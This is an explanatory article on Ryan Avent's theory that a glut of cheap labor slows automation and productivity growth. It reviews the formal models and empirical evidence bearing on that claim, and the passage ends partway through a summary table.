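# Ryan Avent on why cheap labor can hold back productivity

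## What Avent argued

Ryan Avent is an American journalist who covered the world economy for *The Economist* and wrote *The Wealth of Humans* (2016), a book about work in the digital age. Between 2014 and 2017 he developed an explanation of why productivity in rich countries was growing slowly even though technology seemed to be advancing fast. He argued that technology had helped make workers plentiful and cheap, which gave employers little reason to replace them with machines.

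Labor productivity is output per hour worked or per worker. When a machine lets fifty people do what a hundred did before, output per worker in that workplace doubles. If machines are taking jobs all over the economy, national productivity should therefore grow quickly, but for most of the four decades before Avent wrote, it did not. Economists call this combination of weak measured productivity growth and seemingly rapid technical change the productivity paradox. A standard reply to people who worry about robots is that productivity would be growing faster if machines were taking so many jobs.

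Economists also track total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labor or more capital does not explain. If a bakery buys a second oven and bakes more loaves per baker, its labor productivity rises. Its total factor productivity rises only if the extra loaves exceed what the extra oven accounts for. Avent's argument applies most directly to labor productivity, because an employer who decides against buying a machine leaves each worker with less equipment.

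### From a labor glut to labor abundance

Avent made an early version of the argument in *The third great wave* (2014), his special report on the digital revolution for The Economist. He began with two existing explanations of the paradox. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argues that recent inventions are less powerful than they look. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who wrote *Race Against the Machine* (2011), expect the gains to arrive after a long lag. Avent thought the timing of the slowdown was evidence against Gordon's view, and he found the lag plausible but not yet visible in the statistics.

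Avent's own explanation began with the number of workers in the world. He cited an estimate by the McKinsey Global Institute, a consultancy's research arm, that the world added about 1.1 billion jobs outside farming between 1980 and 2010, some 900 million of them in developing countries. Many workers in rich countries now had to compete with this large pool of low-skilled labor, so firms could hold pay down. Low pay gave firms less reason to buy labor-saving technology, because replacing a worker saves less money when wages are low. The Economist concluded that new technology had in this way caught the rich economies in "a cycle of self-limiting productivity growth".

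Avent accepted economists' usual answer to the fear that machines will destroy jobs, which is that it rests on the "lump-of-labor fallacy", the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to go round. Automation makes some people richer, and when they spend their gains they create jobs for the people whose old work has gone. Avent argued that this process runs through pay. A glut of labor clears as a glut of wheat does, by a fall in the price. He was therefore not predicting mass unemployment, and he said so in a later interview, Social Europe's *The Wealth of Humans* (2017). He expected displaced workers to find jobs, but badly paid ones.

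Earlier waves of machinery ended in higher wages. Around 1900 some 40% of Americans worked in agriculture, and over the following century automation cut the farm share below 5% in most rich countries without leaving a permanent glut of workers. Avent credited investment in schooling, which prepared farmers' children for work in factories and offices. He thought schooling was becoming a less effective way to move workers into new jobs, because software had begun to take over parts of legal and accounting work and the jobs in greatest demand called for abstract reasoning or social skills that many graduates lacked.

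The report offered some evidence that firms respond to the price of labor. Carmakers in Europe and Japan, where workers are expensive, used far more industrial robots than carmakers in emerging countries, and Chinese firms began to invest heavily in robots as wages rose there. In Britain, high inflation cut real wages between 2007 and 2013, and employment held up well while productivity did very badly. These examples illustrate the argument more than they test it, because Britain also went through a banking crisis in those years, and rich countries have other reasons to own more robots, such as easier finance and more engineers.

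*The Wealth of Humans* gave the glut a broader cause and called it labor abundance. Avent used the term for a supply of workers, and of machines that can replace them, so large that it holds wages down. In an extract from his writing that autumn, which the economist Brad DeLong posted as Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, Avent attributed the abundance to automation, globalization and the rising productivity of a highly skilled few. Those few can displace other workers even when no robot does. A professor whose online course reaches unlimited numbers of students can do the work of many lecturers, who then compete for other jobs.

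In *Too many people, not enough jobs* (2016), Kingsley's interview with him on the book's release, Avent called the labor glut the main explanation for the paradox. He also attributed part of it to faulty measurement and part to the time it takes to learn how to use an invention. He pointed out that electricity was a nineteenth-century technology but had no major economic effect until the first decades of the twentieth.

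Avent explained the mechanism most fully in a March 2017 essay. The economist Noah Smith quoted its central passages in *Robuts takin' jerbs* (2017), on his blog Noahpinion, and the account below relies on those quotations.

### How cheap labor slows productivity

Avent argued that people who lose their jobs to machines still need an income, so they stay in the labor force. Some move easily into comparable work, but many cannot, and they compete for the remaining jobs with technology and with other people of modest skills. As the economy absorbs these workers, wages stagnate or fall. He argued that this has four effects: employers create more low-productivity jobs, they invest less in labor-saving technology, workers lose bargaining power, and demand weakens across the economy.

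Employers create more low-productivity jobs when wages are low enough to make those jobs worth offering. A store that would never pay someone $25 an hour to greet customers may hire a greeter at the minimum wage, and Avent told Kingsley that a job as "the third Walmart greeter" already looked a little like make-work. Each of these jobs lowers the country's average productivity, even if no existing job becomes less productive. This is a composition effect, a change in average productivity caused by workers moving between more and less productive jobs.

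A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. In an economy of 100 workers, 50 make 10 units each and 50 make 4 units each, so total output is 700 and the average is 7. A new machine then lets 25 workers make the 500 units that used to take 50. Average productivity now depends on what the other 25 do next.

| Situation | People at work | Total output | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
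| Before the machine | 100 | 700 | 7 |
| The 25 take jobs making 2 units each | 100 | 750 | 7.5 |
| The 25 stop working | 75 | 700 | 9.33 |

The machine has doubled output per worker in half the economy, from 10 units to 20. If the 25 displaced workers take poor jobs, the national average rises by only 7%. If they stop working, it rises by 33%, although total output is then lower, at 700 units instead of 750. Even if the 25 produced nothing in their new jobs, the average would be 7, the same as before the machine. Moving workers into poor jobs can therefore hide a gain in productivity, but in this example it cannot make the average fall.

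Cheap labor also weakens the incentive to invest, and in that case the productivity gain never happens. Avent's example in the 2016 interview was Amazon's warehouses. Amazon had already invested in robotics, including the warehouse-robot maker Kiva, and Avent thought it could automate all the jobs in the buildings. But he told Kingsley that doing so made no economic sense while people were queuing to work for $11 or $12 an hour. He made the same point in 2017 about shops, which don't need automatic tills while cashiers are cheap.

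In another invented example, a machine does the work of one full-time employee and costs $30,000 a year, including purchase, power and repairs. At 2,000 hours a year, an employee on $12 an hour costs $24,000, so the firm would lose $6,000 a year by buying the machine. An employee on $16 an hour costs $32,000, so the machine would save $2,000. The firm breaks even at a wage of $15 an hour. The technology is the same in both cases, but an observer who saw only the warehouse staffed at $12 might wrongly conclude that nobody had invented the machine.

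Machines also usually get cheaper. If the same machine cost $20,000 a year, it would be cheaper than even the $12 worker. The interviewer for Social Europe raised this objection with Avent, citing reports that the electronics manufacturer Foxconn had replaced some 20,000 low-paid workers in China with robots. Avent conceded the point and described a race to the bottom that humans were bound to lose. On this account, cheap labor delays automation in a given job only while wages stay below the machine's cost, and the delay ends sooner the faster machines improve.

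Bargaining power matters because workers who are easy to replace are in no position to ask for higher pay. In Bedell's *After work* (2017), an interview for the think tank Centre for London, Avent said that technology gives firms many ways to displace workers whenever they press for higher wages, and that firms can now use it to frustrate those only beginning to organize. As Smith noted, weak bargaining power by itself explains low pay better than it explains low productivity. It is part of the argument because it helps keep wages below the $15 threshold.

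The effect on demand concerns the whole economy. When wages stagnate, the labor share, the part of national income paid to workers rather than owners of capital, tends to fall. More income then goes to rich people, who save much of it. Avent told Bedell that this kept economies in "near-slump conditions". Economists use the term secular stagnation for a lasting shortage of demand in which desired saving exceeds desired investment even at very low interest rates. Firms with poor sales also hire less, so the glut of labor persists. The link from weak demand to weak productivity is less direct, because it requires some further reason why slow sales should make production less efficient. For instance, firms may put off buying new equipment when they do not expect to sell more.

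### Why the safety net decides the outcome

All four effects depend on displaced workers looking for another job at almost any wage, so Avent included a weak safety net in his theory. In the essay he wrote of a world in which "dropping out of the labour force leads to a life of poverty". The year before, he had told Kingsley that support for people outside work exists but is so ungenerous that most of them go back and look for new jobs, and pay stagnates as they do.

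In the warehouse example, suppose that a person who lost a job to a machine could live on public support worth $28,000 a year. A job paying $24,000 would then attract hardly anyone, and the employer would have to raise its offer. Once the offer passed $30,000, the machine would be cheaper. Fewer people would work in the warehouse, but each would produce more, so average productivity in the country would rise, as would the share of adults without a job. With no support, the same person would take the $24,000 job and the employer would not buy the machine. Two countries with the same technology could therefore report quite different productivity growth because they treat people without work differently.

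Avent also argued that the safety net explains why technological disruption can appear in the statistics as high employment with poor growth in pay and productivity. He regarded that combination as "what you'd expect to see if technological progress were occurring rapidly" while support outside work was thin. But one would also expect it if technology had stopped improving very much, so the aggregate figures alone are not enough to favor Avent's view over Gordon's. His argument needs evidence for each of its steps, especially the claim that employers automate less when labor is cheap.

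### What he wanted governments to do

In 2014 Avent sorted the possible remedies into three groups, which would make less-skilled workers more productive, turn them into more-skilled workers, or support the incomes of people who could not earn a living. The first group included looser occupational licensing and more housebuilding in cities with good jobs, and the second included better schools. Licensing by then covered nearly a third of American jobs, against about 5% in the 1950s. To support incomes, The Economist favored wage subsidies, which are state payments that top up low earnings, and noted that the American version gave a childless worker at most $496 a year. Germany's short-time work scheme had worked as a temporary measure. Employees accepted fewer hours instead of layoffs, and the government made up part of the lost pay. If the disruption proved very severe, governments might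 consider a universal basic income, a payment to every working-age adult that was just enough to live on.

Avent's theory made him wary of minimum wages. He thought modest increases might raise productivity by reducing staff turnover or prompting firms to invest in their workers. But as basic work becomes easier to automate, smaller wage increases are enough to make firms replace people with machines. Higher wages would then raise productivity but also put more people out of work.

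Wage subsidies fit the theory less well than Avent allowed. They draw people into work and let employers keep offering $12 an hour, so the $30,000 machine is still not worth buying. There is a good case for subsidies as a way to raise the incomes of low-paid workers, but nothing in his reasoning suggests that they would speed up productivity growth. A basic income large enough to let people refuse bad jobs would have the opposite effect, making labor scarcer and more expensive.

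Avent expected governments to reach a basic income slowly. He told Kingsley that they would probably get there through more free public services and more wage subsidies. He saw the obstacle as political, because a basic income cuts the link between benefits and work. In his interview with Bedell, he imagined 30–40% of the population paying heavy taxes to support everyone else, which he thought voters would accept only after a much deeper crisis of work. In 2017 he told Social Europe that his immediate priorities were to increase wage subsidies, take demand much more seriously and then spend heavily on infrastructure and basic research. He added that tight labor markets, in which employers compete for scarce workers, could solve a lot of problems. His theory implies that they should also make it more worthwhile for employers to buy machines.

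Avent later left journalism for a job in finance, and he does not appear to have restated the productivity argument since 2023 or applied it to the AI systems that have spread since then. His newsletter resumed in 2026, after a gap of nearly three years, with *And we're back*, a post about the crisis of liberalism. Avent's *In Good Faith* (2026) is about the beliefs that hold societies together. He said in Lindsey's *Modern faith with Ryan Avent* (2026) that this interest grew partly out of a chapter on company culture in *The Wealth of Humans*. His one recent comment on the main theme of *The Wealth of Humans* came in a podcast about cities, The Overhead Wire's *(Unedited) Podcast Transcript 581* (2026). He summed up the book as being about robots taking the jobs, and said that it had been "a little before its time" and that he rather wished it were coming out now.

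## Does the argument hold in a formal model?

Avent made his argument in words. A formal model can expose a step that does not follow, because the economist has to state each assumption. Paul Krugman, a Nobel laureate in economics, modeled part of the argument in a March 2017 blog post, "Robot Geometry". The account below follows Noah Smith's description of the model on Noahpinion. Smith was not sure that Krugman had captured exactly what Avent meant, but he found the model interesting in its own right.

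### One good, two techniques

In Krugman's model, the economy makes a single good, and firms can make it in two ways. Technique A uses a lot of capital, such as robots, and little labor, while technique B does the reverse. If only A improves, wages fall and more people work with technique B.

Some invented numbers show why. An economy has 100 units of capital and 100 workers. Making one unit of the good takes 4 units of capital and 1 worker with A, or 1 unit of capital and 4 workers with B. All the capital and all the workers are busy only when each technique produces 20 units, so total output is 40. Competition pushes the cost of a unit down to its price, which is 1. If *w* is the wage and *r* is the return on a unit of capital, then:

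- Technique A: 4*r* + *w* = 1
- Technique B: *r* + 4*w* = 1

Both equations hold only when *w* and *r* are each 0.2.

An invention now halves the labor that A needs, so A's equation becomes 4*r* + 0.5*w* = 1. At the old wage and return, a unit made with A would cost 0.9, so firms expand A. They need more capital to do this, but the supply is fixed, so they bid its return up to 0.226. Firms using B have to pay the higher return too. Their technique hasn't improved, so they can break even only by paying workers less, and the wage falls by about 3%.

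| Change in technology | Output | Wage | Return to capital | Workers in B | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 80 | 50% |
| A needs half as much labor | 41.9 | 0.194 | 0.226 | 90 | 46% |
| A and B both need 10% less of everything | 44.4 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 80 | 50% |
| Only A needs 10% less of everything | 42.2 | 0.193 | 0.230 | 80 | 46% |

The invention doubles output per worker in A, from 1 unit to 2, but output per worker in the whole economy rises by only 5%. About ten people lose their jobs in A and move to B, where a worker makes a quarter of a unit. This is the composition effect that Avent described. This effect depends on the kind of invention. When A saves capital and labor in equal proportion, as in the last row, the wage still falls but nobody changes jobs.

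The model leaves out the effect of labor supply on wages, which matters a great deal to Avent. As long as firms use both techniques, the two equations determine the wage, and neither includes the number of workers. With the original techniques and 120 workers instead of 100, the wage would still be 0.2. The extra workers would find jobs in B, and output per worker would fall by 8%. So a glut of labor can lower average productivity in this model without lowering anyone's pay, and a better safety net would not raise pay by drawing people out of work. Getting the wage effect Avent described would require adding techniques worse than B, which firms would adopt only at lower wages, or giving employers some bargaining power.

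The model also leaves out institutions, for the same reason. Campbell (2017), in *Robots and Inequality*, objected that Germany and Japan also have plenty of robots but have not had America's rise in inequality, and he attributed this to differences in labor-market institutions and top tax rates. Avent's emphasis on the safety net leaves room for such differences between countries, but Krugman's diagram does not. Vienneau (2017), in *Krugman Confused On Trade, Capital Theory*, made the more basic objection that economists cannot in general speak of a quantity of capital before they know prices. This objection does not undermine the arithmetic above, because its capital can be 100 identical machines. It matters more when fitting the model to a real economy, where capital includes both warehouses and software.

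### Smith's two objections

Smith's first objection on Noahpinion was that the model explains falling wages but not a slowdown in productivity. In the model, faster progress in robots hurts workers but raises productivity. If the invention cuts the labor A needs by three quarters instead of half, the wage falls by nearly 5% instead of 3%, and output rises by 7% instead of 5%.

Wages and productivity can both slow down only if something else goes wrong, and Smith suggested that the problem was technique B. In the last two rows of the table, output and wages each rise by 11% when both techniques improve by 10%. When A still improves by 10% but B stops improving, output rises by less than 6% and the wage falls by about 4%. The cause would then be a slowdown in the technology that lets people compete with machines. Smith described this as "a world where robots are the only thing still rising".

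Smith offered only a hint of evidence. Since the early 1970s, total factor productivity has grown faster in durable goods than in nondurables, a category that includes many services. If making durables takes more capital, labor-intensive production may have stalled, perhaps because of expensive energy, a limit to gains from education, or government policy. Smith thought the idea would be hard to verify because economists would need strong assumptions to distinguish technology that helps workers from technology that replaces them.

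His second objection was that the process should limit itself. If robots push wages down and low wages discourage firms from buying robots, automation slows and workers get some relief. He thought the effect on demand would also limit itself, because a recession caused by low pay would slow automation and let wages recover.

Avent could accept much of this. His 2014 report in The Economist called productivity growth "self-limiting", and a self-limiting process does not have to return to where it began. In the warehouse example, automation stops pushing pay down once a worker costs less than the machine, but pay still cannot rise above the machine's cost, and that ceiling falls as machines get cheaper.

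Avent could also reply that Krugman modeled only part of his argument. The model has a fixed stock of capital that is always fully employed, and the invention comes from outside the model. Firms in it cannot decide against buying a machine or run short of customers, so it cannot be used to test Avent's claims about investment or demand.

The first objection still shows that the argument is ambiguous. Avent might be making the weaker claim that productivity grows more slowly than technology would allow, or the stronger claim that faster technical progress makes productivity growth fall. In the example, productivity doubles in A but rises by only 5% overall, which supports the weaker claim. Without the invention, productivity would not have grown at all, so the example contradicts the stronger claim. The weaker claim is enough to answer people who say that robots cannot be taking jobs while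 productivity growth is low. But explaining why growth is lower than it used to be requires either the stronger claim or another cause.

### Growth that fades as automation proceeds

Adair Turner, who chaired the Institute for New Economic Thinking, a research foundation, defended the stronger claim that faster technical progress will mean slower measured productivity growth (*Capitalism in the age of robots*, 2018). He began with 100 farmers who become twice as productive, so that 50 can grow all the food. If the other 50 go to work in factories and become just as productive, output per person doubles, and the process can repeat indefinitely. But if the remaining farmers own all the land and want servants instead of washing machines, output less than doubles. If nobody can automate a servant's work, growth approaches zero even though farming keeps improving. William Baumol had made the underlying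 point in 1967, that an economy's growth depends as much on the sectors workers move into as on the ones they leave.

Krugman's model behaves similarly when the invention is repeated. If A's labor need halves three times in a row, output rises by 4.8%, then 2.2%, then 1.0%. Output can never exceed 43.75 units, because A already employs so few people that little labor is left to save. Two economies can now be compared, one in which A's labor need halves once a decade and one in which it halves twice a decade.

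| Growth in output | First decade | Second decade |
|---|---|---|
| A's labor need halves once a decade | 4.8% | 2.2% |
| A's labor need halves twice a decade | 7.1% | 1.6% |

In the second decade, the economy with faster technical progress grows more slowly, although it is still richer. So Smith's objection is right about the period when technology speeds up, but it need not hold afterwards. This result helps Avent only if B has stalled and capital is scarce. It would also imply a burst of growth before the slowdown.

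In another version of Turner's example, 25 of the displaced farmers become criminals and the other 25 become police. Everyone is busy, but there is no more food and no new service that anyone enjoys. Turner called such work zero-sum, meaning that people compete over shares of what the economy produces without adding to it. His examples included divorce lawyers, tax accountants, advertisers and much financial trading, and he pointed out that many of these people earn a great deal. They also have some protection from automation, because if software finds legal precedents faster, both sides in a case may search harder. Unlike Avent's explanation, this one requires neither low wages nor a reluctance to invest. It also makes the measured slowdown depend partly on accounting conventions, since national accounts add a divorce lawyer's fee to final output but treat a company's legal bill as a cost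 of making something else.

Turner and Avent do agree that people take low-productivity jobs because they need to earn a living and have no other claim on the gains from automation. Turner argued that if all the farmers had owned land and shared the gains equally, they might have worked shorter hours and done their own housework, and output per hour would have grown much faster.

### Whether wages have to fall

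Wages fell in the two-technique example because capital was scarce, but over a long enough period savers can supply more of it. In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2017) worked out what then happens to wages, assuming that doubling every input doubles output, markets are competitive, and the interest rate does not change. Under these conditions, new technology raises the average real wage unless machines and other investment goods become more expensive relative to consumer goods, and most data show their relative price falling. Some groups of workers can still lose, but at least one must gain, and if there is only one type of worker, the wage must rise.

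The reasoning for a single good and a single type of worker is short. Wages are what remains of output after the owners of capital take their return, so the change in total wages is

total change in wages = extra output from the new technology − capital × change in its return.

Extra capital earns only what it adds to output, so it doesn't reduce what workers receive. If the return stays constant, the last term is zero and workers receive the whole gain. In the two-technique example, the return on 100 units of capital rose from 0.2 to 0.226. The owners of that capital received about 2.6 units more, but output rose by only 1.9, so workers lost about 0.7 units.

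Suppose instead that savers provide more capital until the return is back to 0.2. With the improved technique A, capital then costs 0.8 per unit of output, which leaves 0.2 to pay the half a worker each unit requires. The wage is therefore 0.4, twice what it was before the invention. B is unprofitable at that wage, so all 100 workers move to A, where they use 800 units of capital to produce 200 units of output. Labor's share of income still falls from 50% to 20%. As Caselli and Manning noted, a higher average wage does not imply a higher labor share.

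But the capital stock has to grow eightfold first, and until it does, firms still use both techniques and the wage stays at 0.194. Caselli and Manning compared economies that had finished adjusting and did not model the years in between. Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2017) did, assuming that robots replace labor more readily than other capital does and that only capitalists and skilled workers save. In their main version, real wages fall at first and eventually rise, but the rise can take generations to arrive. Krugman's result can therefore be right soon after the invention, and Caselli and Manning's once the economy has adjusted.

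Avent could also question the assumptions. Caselli and Manning accepted that average wages might fall if new technology let firms charge higher markups, raised the interest rate, or depended on a scarce input such as a rare earth, whose owners would collect the gains. Avent could also drop their assumption of competitive markets and suppose that employers have the upper hand in bargaining. A higher interest rate, however, is hard to fit with the rest of his account. In Krugman's model wages fall because capital becomes more expensive, but Avent described an economy with weak investment and very low interest rates. The return on robots could rise while the interest on safe bonds fell, but he would need to explain why so little of the available saving went into robots.

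Krugman still believes that technology can hurt workers in this way. In *Technology, Capital and Skills*, Krugman (2026) used the term capital-biased technological change for progress that reduces demand for labor while increasing demand for capital. He credited the idea to David Ricardo, who in 1821 withdrew his earlier assurances that machinery would not harm workers. A strong enough bias can lower wages while GDP rises, as in the 2017 model. Krugman added that over the previous few months he had become somewhat less pessimistic about artificial intelligence in this respect, and more worried about what it would do to the value of traditional skills.

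### When scarce labor encourages invention

Krugman's model leaves out the weaker incentive to invest, a part of Avent's argument that has a long history in economics. H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that American industry mechanized faster than British industry in the nineteenth century because American labor was scarce. Robert Allen later made a similar case about the spinning jenny, which spread quickly in high-wage Britain and slowly in France and India. Avent's claim is the converse, that abundant labor should discourage mechanization.

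Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, showed that scarce labor encourages innovation only for some kinds of technology. Scarce labor makes it more valuable to save a worker, but it also leaves fewer workers to use a new technology and cuts the profits of the firms that might buy it. Scarcity encourages technical advance if better technology lowers the marginal product of labor, which is the output that one more worker would add, and discourages it if better technology raises the marginal product. Acemoglu calls technology that lowers the marginal product strongly labor saving.

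The two-technique economy contains both cases. Halving the labor that technique A needs lowers the wage, and therefore the marginal product of labor, so the invention is strongly labor saving. It adds 2.06 units of output in an economy with 80 workers and 1.81 in one with 120. An inventor who could collect part of that gain would have less reason to develop it where labor was abundant, as Avent argued. By contrast, an improvement that cuts every input of both techniques by 10% adds 4 units with 80 workers and 4.9 with 120, so abundant labor makes it more attractive.

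Most standard models of growth assume that technology raises the marginal product of labor, and the long rise in wages since industrialization suggests that much of it has. Acemoglu pointed out that even if past inventions raised wages, the next one may lower them at the margin. He also thought the effect could differ between periods and industries. Avent's mechanism is therefore more plausible for warehouse robots than for technology in general.

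Even where the condition holds, cheap labor may do less damage than one would infer from the productivity figures. Acemoglu showed that firms in a fully competitive economy already choose the technology that gives the most output after paying for the technology itself, so pushing them toward a different one cannot raise that net output. A warehouse that hires a person for $24,000 instead of using a machine that costs $30,000 has lower output per worker, but it wastes nothing. The economy loses out only if the machine would have brought some further benefit that the warehouse ignores. For example, other firms might have learned from the warehouse's experience with the machine, or the manufacturer might have used the sale to pay for a better model.

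## Do firms automate less when labor is cheap?

In theory, cheap labor can discourage automation or encourage it, depending on what the machines do. Evidence is hard to find because high wages may lead firms to buy machines, but machines can also raise wages by making workers more productive. The most useful studies therefore look for changes in the cost or supply of labor that were unrelated to technology.

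### High wages in economic history

Habakkuk and Allen linked costly labor to mechanization long before Avent, and Brad DeLong connected their work to his in a 2016 post for Equitable Growth. He argued that most new techniques start out using less of one input and more of another, rather than being better in every respect, so whether they are profitable depends heavily on local prices.

The economic historian Gavin Wright applied the idea to the United States in the twentieth century, in an article that the economist J. W. Mason summarized on his blog. In the 1920s, productivity growth in American manufacturing jumped from 1.5% a year to over 5%. The real price of labor in that decade was 50% to 70% higher than ten years earlier. Most factories adopted electric power only then, although they could have done so decades earlier. Avent had cited the same delay as an example of how long firms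 take to learn to use an invention, while Wright attributed it partly to low wages.

Wright saw the same pattern in the late 1990s, when productivity accelerated even in retail, where it had usually grown slowly. Real hourly wages had begun to rise in the middle of the decade after more than twenty years of decline, and unemployment fell below 4%. Wright credited the Federal Reserve, which had let employment approach the limits of the labor supply. Much of the technology was old. Of the eleven main uses of computing in retail at the time, which included scanning and sales-based ordering, only e-business would have been unfamiliar in the 1970s and 1980s.

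These episodes cannot show that higher wages caused the investment, because a boom also brings firms more customers and easier credit, and computers were getting much cheaper in the 1990s. There was upward pressure on wages in the 1970s too, and Wright acknowledged that the main result then was inflation. Mason thought Avent was clearly right that low wages discourage investment, but did not think Wright had made a decisive case.

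Machines may also have worked differently with labor in the nineteenth century, which is another problem with examples from that time. In *People and Machines*, Lafortune, Lewis and Tessada (2019) used immigration to American counties between 1860 and 1930 to study manufacturing. They found that machinery at first complemented illiterate workers even more than literate ones, so a factory owner who could hire more illiterate workers had more reason to invest. Around 1890 the balance began to shift toward literate workers. This result fits poorly with Habakkuk's account of the same century, and it makes the period he studied a poor guide to the one Avent writes about.

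### When workers leave or arrive

When the Johnson administration ended the bracero program with Mexico on December 31, 1964, it created a natural experiment, in which an outside event helps researchers separate cause from correlation. The program had brought almost half a million Mexican workers a year to American farms for seasonal work, and the administration ended it to improve pay and employment for American farm workers. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compared states by how heavily their farms had relied on braceros in 1955. In six states, including California and Texas, braceros had made up more than 20% of hired seasonal labor.

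Since the late 1950s, California's tomato growers had been able to buy a harvesting machine that roughly doubled output per harvest worker, but few had done so. Adoption soared as soon as the bracero program ended, but not in Ohio, where tomato growers had lost no braceros. There is similar but weaker evidence for cotton and sugar beets. Growers of asparagus, strawberries, lettuce and several other crops had no comparable machine to buy, and production of most of these crops fell in the affected states and stayed down.

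Farm wages rose no faster in the states that lost the most workers. In a state where braceros had been 30% of the workforce, pay should have risen by about 12% if farmers had changed nothing about how they farmed, or by about 3% if they had only bought more of the kind of equipment they already used. The data are inconsistent with both predictions. American workers also didn't take noticeably more farm jobs. Clemens and colleagues explained this with a model much like Krugman's two-technique economy. In that model, when some farms pick by hand and others by machine, a loss of workers shifts land from hand-picking to machines without changing the wage.

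The bracero case supports Avent's link between the supply of labor and the use of machines, but not the role he gave wages. Growers mechanized after losing workers, even though pay didn't visibly rise relative to other states. By the same logic, a glut of labor could slow automation without pushing wages down. The evidence on wages covers most of the country, but the evidence on machines comes from a few crops. The states that relied most on braceros supported the program in Congress to the end, which makes it less likely that growers let it die because they already planned to mechanize.

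The Mississippi flood of 1927 also drove workers away. The river broke its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. White planters controlled many of the refugee camps, where guards forced Black laborers to work and beat some who tried to leave. Many Black families then left the area for good. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Hornbeck and Naidu (2013) compared 163 counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee by how much of each had flooded, adjusting for earlier differences. By 1930 the Black share of the population had fallen by about 14% in flooded counties relative to the others.

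Until then, Southern planters had hardly used the tractors available for planting and cultivation. One possible reason is that they hired workers by the year to have enough hands for the cotton harvest, and a tractor saves little in spring if the workers are there anyway. The value of farm equipment in the flooded counties recovered by 1930 and then pulled ahead. By 1940 it was between 46% and 81% higher in a fully flooded county than the trend in dry counties would imply, depending on which other differences between counties the estimate allows for. Tractors also spread faster, though by 1940 the flood had added only about four per hundred farms.

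The gap widened for decades. If planters had only been replacing lost equipment, they would have done so at once and the gap would have closed. Counties near other large Southern rivers, which had no such flood, showed no similar change. Hornbeck and Naidu had no county wage data, so they could not check whether planters had to pay more. They did find that land values did not jump after the flood, which suggests that landowners did not expect to gain from mechanizing. The planters had fought to keep their workers, and cheap labor had evidently been profitable for them. Labor was also cheap for reasons that have little to do with a modern labor glut, including the threat of violence and laws that restricted Black workers' movement.

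In *Immigration, Skill Mix, and Capital Skill Complementarity* (2011), Ethan Lewis, who also worked on the bracero study, examined an increase in labor supply, which is closer to what Avent described. In the 1980s and 1990s, immigration brought many workers without a high-school diploma to some American cities and few to others. Immigrants tend to settle near earlier arrivals from the same country, which helped Lewis separate the effect of immigration from that of local demand for workers. He found that manufacturing plants installed less machinery per unit of output in cities where less-skilled labor grew faster. In an earlier working paper, he had found the same tendency among plants in the same narrow industry. Some of those plants stopped using automation equipment between 1988 and 1993.

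The effect was modest. The estimate in *Immigration and Production Technology*, Lewis's 2012 review of the field, implies that a 10% rise in the number of high-school dropouts per graduate went with about 1.6% less equipment per unit of output. Relative wages did respond to the supply of workers in this case, but in simulations based on his estimates, they moved about 40% less than they would have if machinery had suited both groups equally. By buying fewer machines, employers left more work for people with little schooling, which limited the damage to their pay. Smith predicted this kind of self-limiting process in his reply to Avent.

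Other research in the same review is less favorable. Giovanni Peri found no significant fall in capital per unit of output in American states that received more immigrants. But Peri had to infer each state's capital from its mix of industries, so he would have missed firms that changed their methods without changing industry. Such changes can be large. Christian Dustmann and Albrecht Glitz estimated that changes within existing firms accounted for 71% of the adjustment to immigrants' skills in Germany.

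### Wages, aging and the invention of machines

Machine makers sell to many countries, so economists can compare firms whose customers face different wages. In *Induced Automation Innovation* (2024), Hémous, Olsen and colleagues studied 3,236 firms that patented automation machinery between 1997 and 2011. They classified patents as automation if they belonged to categories of machinery in which terms such as "robot" and "numerical control" were common. They used each firm's earlier patents to estimate how much it depended on each of 41 countries. They could then compare, for example, a German firm whose customers were mostly in countries where low-skill wages were rising fast with a German firm whose customers were elsewhere.

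When the low-skill wages their customers paid rose by 1%, firms filed 2% to 5% more automation patents two years later. The same firms' other machinery patents hardly responded, so the result does not simply reflect a general rise in patenting.

Higher wages for skilled workers reduced automation patents by about as much as higher low-skill wages increased them. If all wages rose by the same percentage, the two effects would roughly cancel. Automation seems to depend on how much less-skilled workers cost compared with skilled ones. That fits Avent's picture of a few highly productive workers and a glut of others, but it gives no reason to expect less automation when pay is low for everyone.

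Germany's Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005 come closest to a test of what happens when labor becomes cheaper. The reforms increased the supply of labor and lowered its cost, especially for low-skill work. Hémous and colleagues found that after the reforms, foreign machine makers with more exposure to Germany produced fewer automation inventions than those with less exposure. The reforms also cut benefits for many of the long-term unemployed, so they are also relevant to Avent's claim about the safety net.

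They also cite evidence on the global supply of workers, where Avent's argument began. Jan Bena and Elena Simintzi found that after the 1999 trade agreement between the United States and China, firms with better access to Chinese labor devoted a smaller share of their innovation to production processes. This is only indirect evidence that firms automate less when labor is cheap, because a new process may save materials instead of labor.

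Minimum-wage laws make low-paid work more expensive. Hémous and colleagues found that higher minimum wages led to more automation patents in the countries where they could measure minimum wages. Among the studies they cite, Fan, Hu and Tang (2021) found that minimum-wage increases led Chinese firms to adopt industrial robots. Lordan and Neumark (2018) found that increases caused job losses among workers in occupations that employers could automate. Those losses are consistent with machines taking over the work, though employers might also have cut jobs without replacing the workers.

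These results may not extend to artificial intelligence, which can do some of the work of well-paid professionals. Higher pay for skilled workers reduced the invention of automated machinery, but it could encourage the invention of software that replaces them. The researchers call for research on this question in *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*, AlphaGalileo's press release on the patent study.

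Aging offers another test because it makes middle-aged workers, who do much of the manual work in factories, scarcer. A country's age structure depends largely on births decades earlier, which robots cannot have influenced. In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) found that countries aging faster adopted more robots and invented more automation technology. The United States had 9.1 industrial robots per thousand manufacturing workers in 2014, according to NBER's *Automation Can Be a Response to an Aging Workforce*, and Japan had far more. The researchers estimate, according to MIT News, that Germany's older population accounts for 80% of the gap in robot use between Germany and the United States. Aging is a less clean test than the end of the bracero program because it may also change how much a country saves and what its people buy.

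### Adopting machines, inventing them and raising productivity

Avent wanted to explain weak productivity growth, but few of these studies measured productivity.

| Study | Adoption | Invention | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemens and colleagues | Harvesting and field machinery | No | No |
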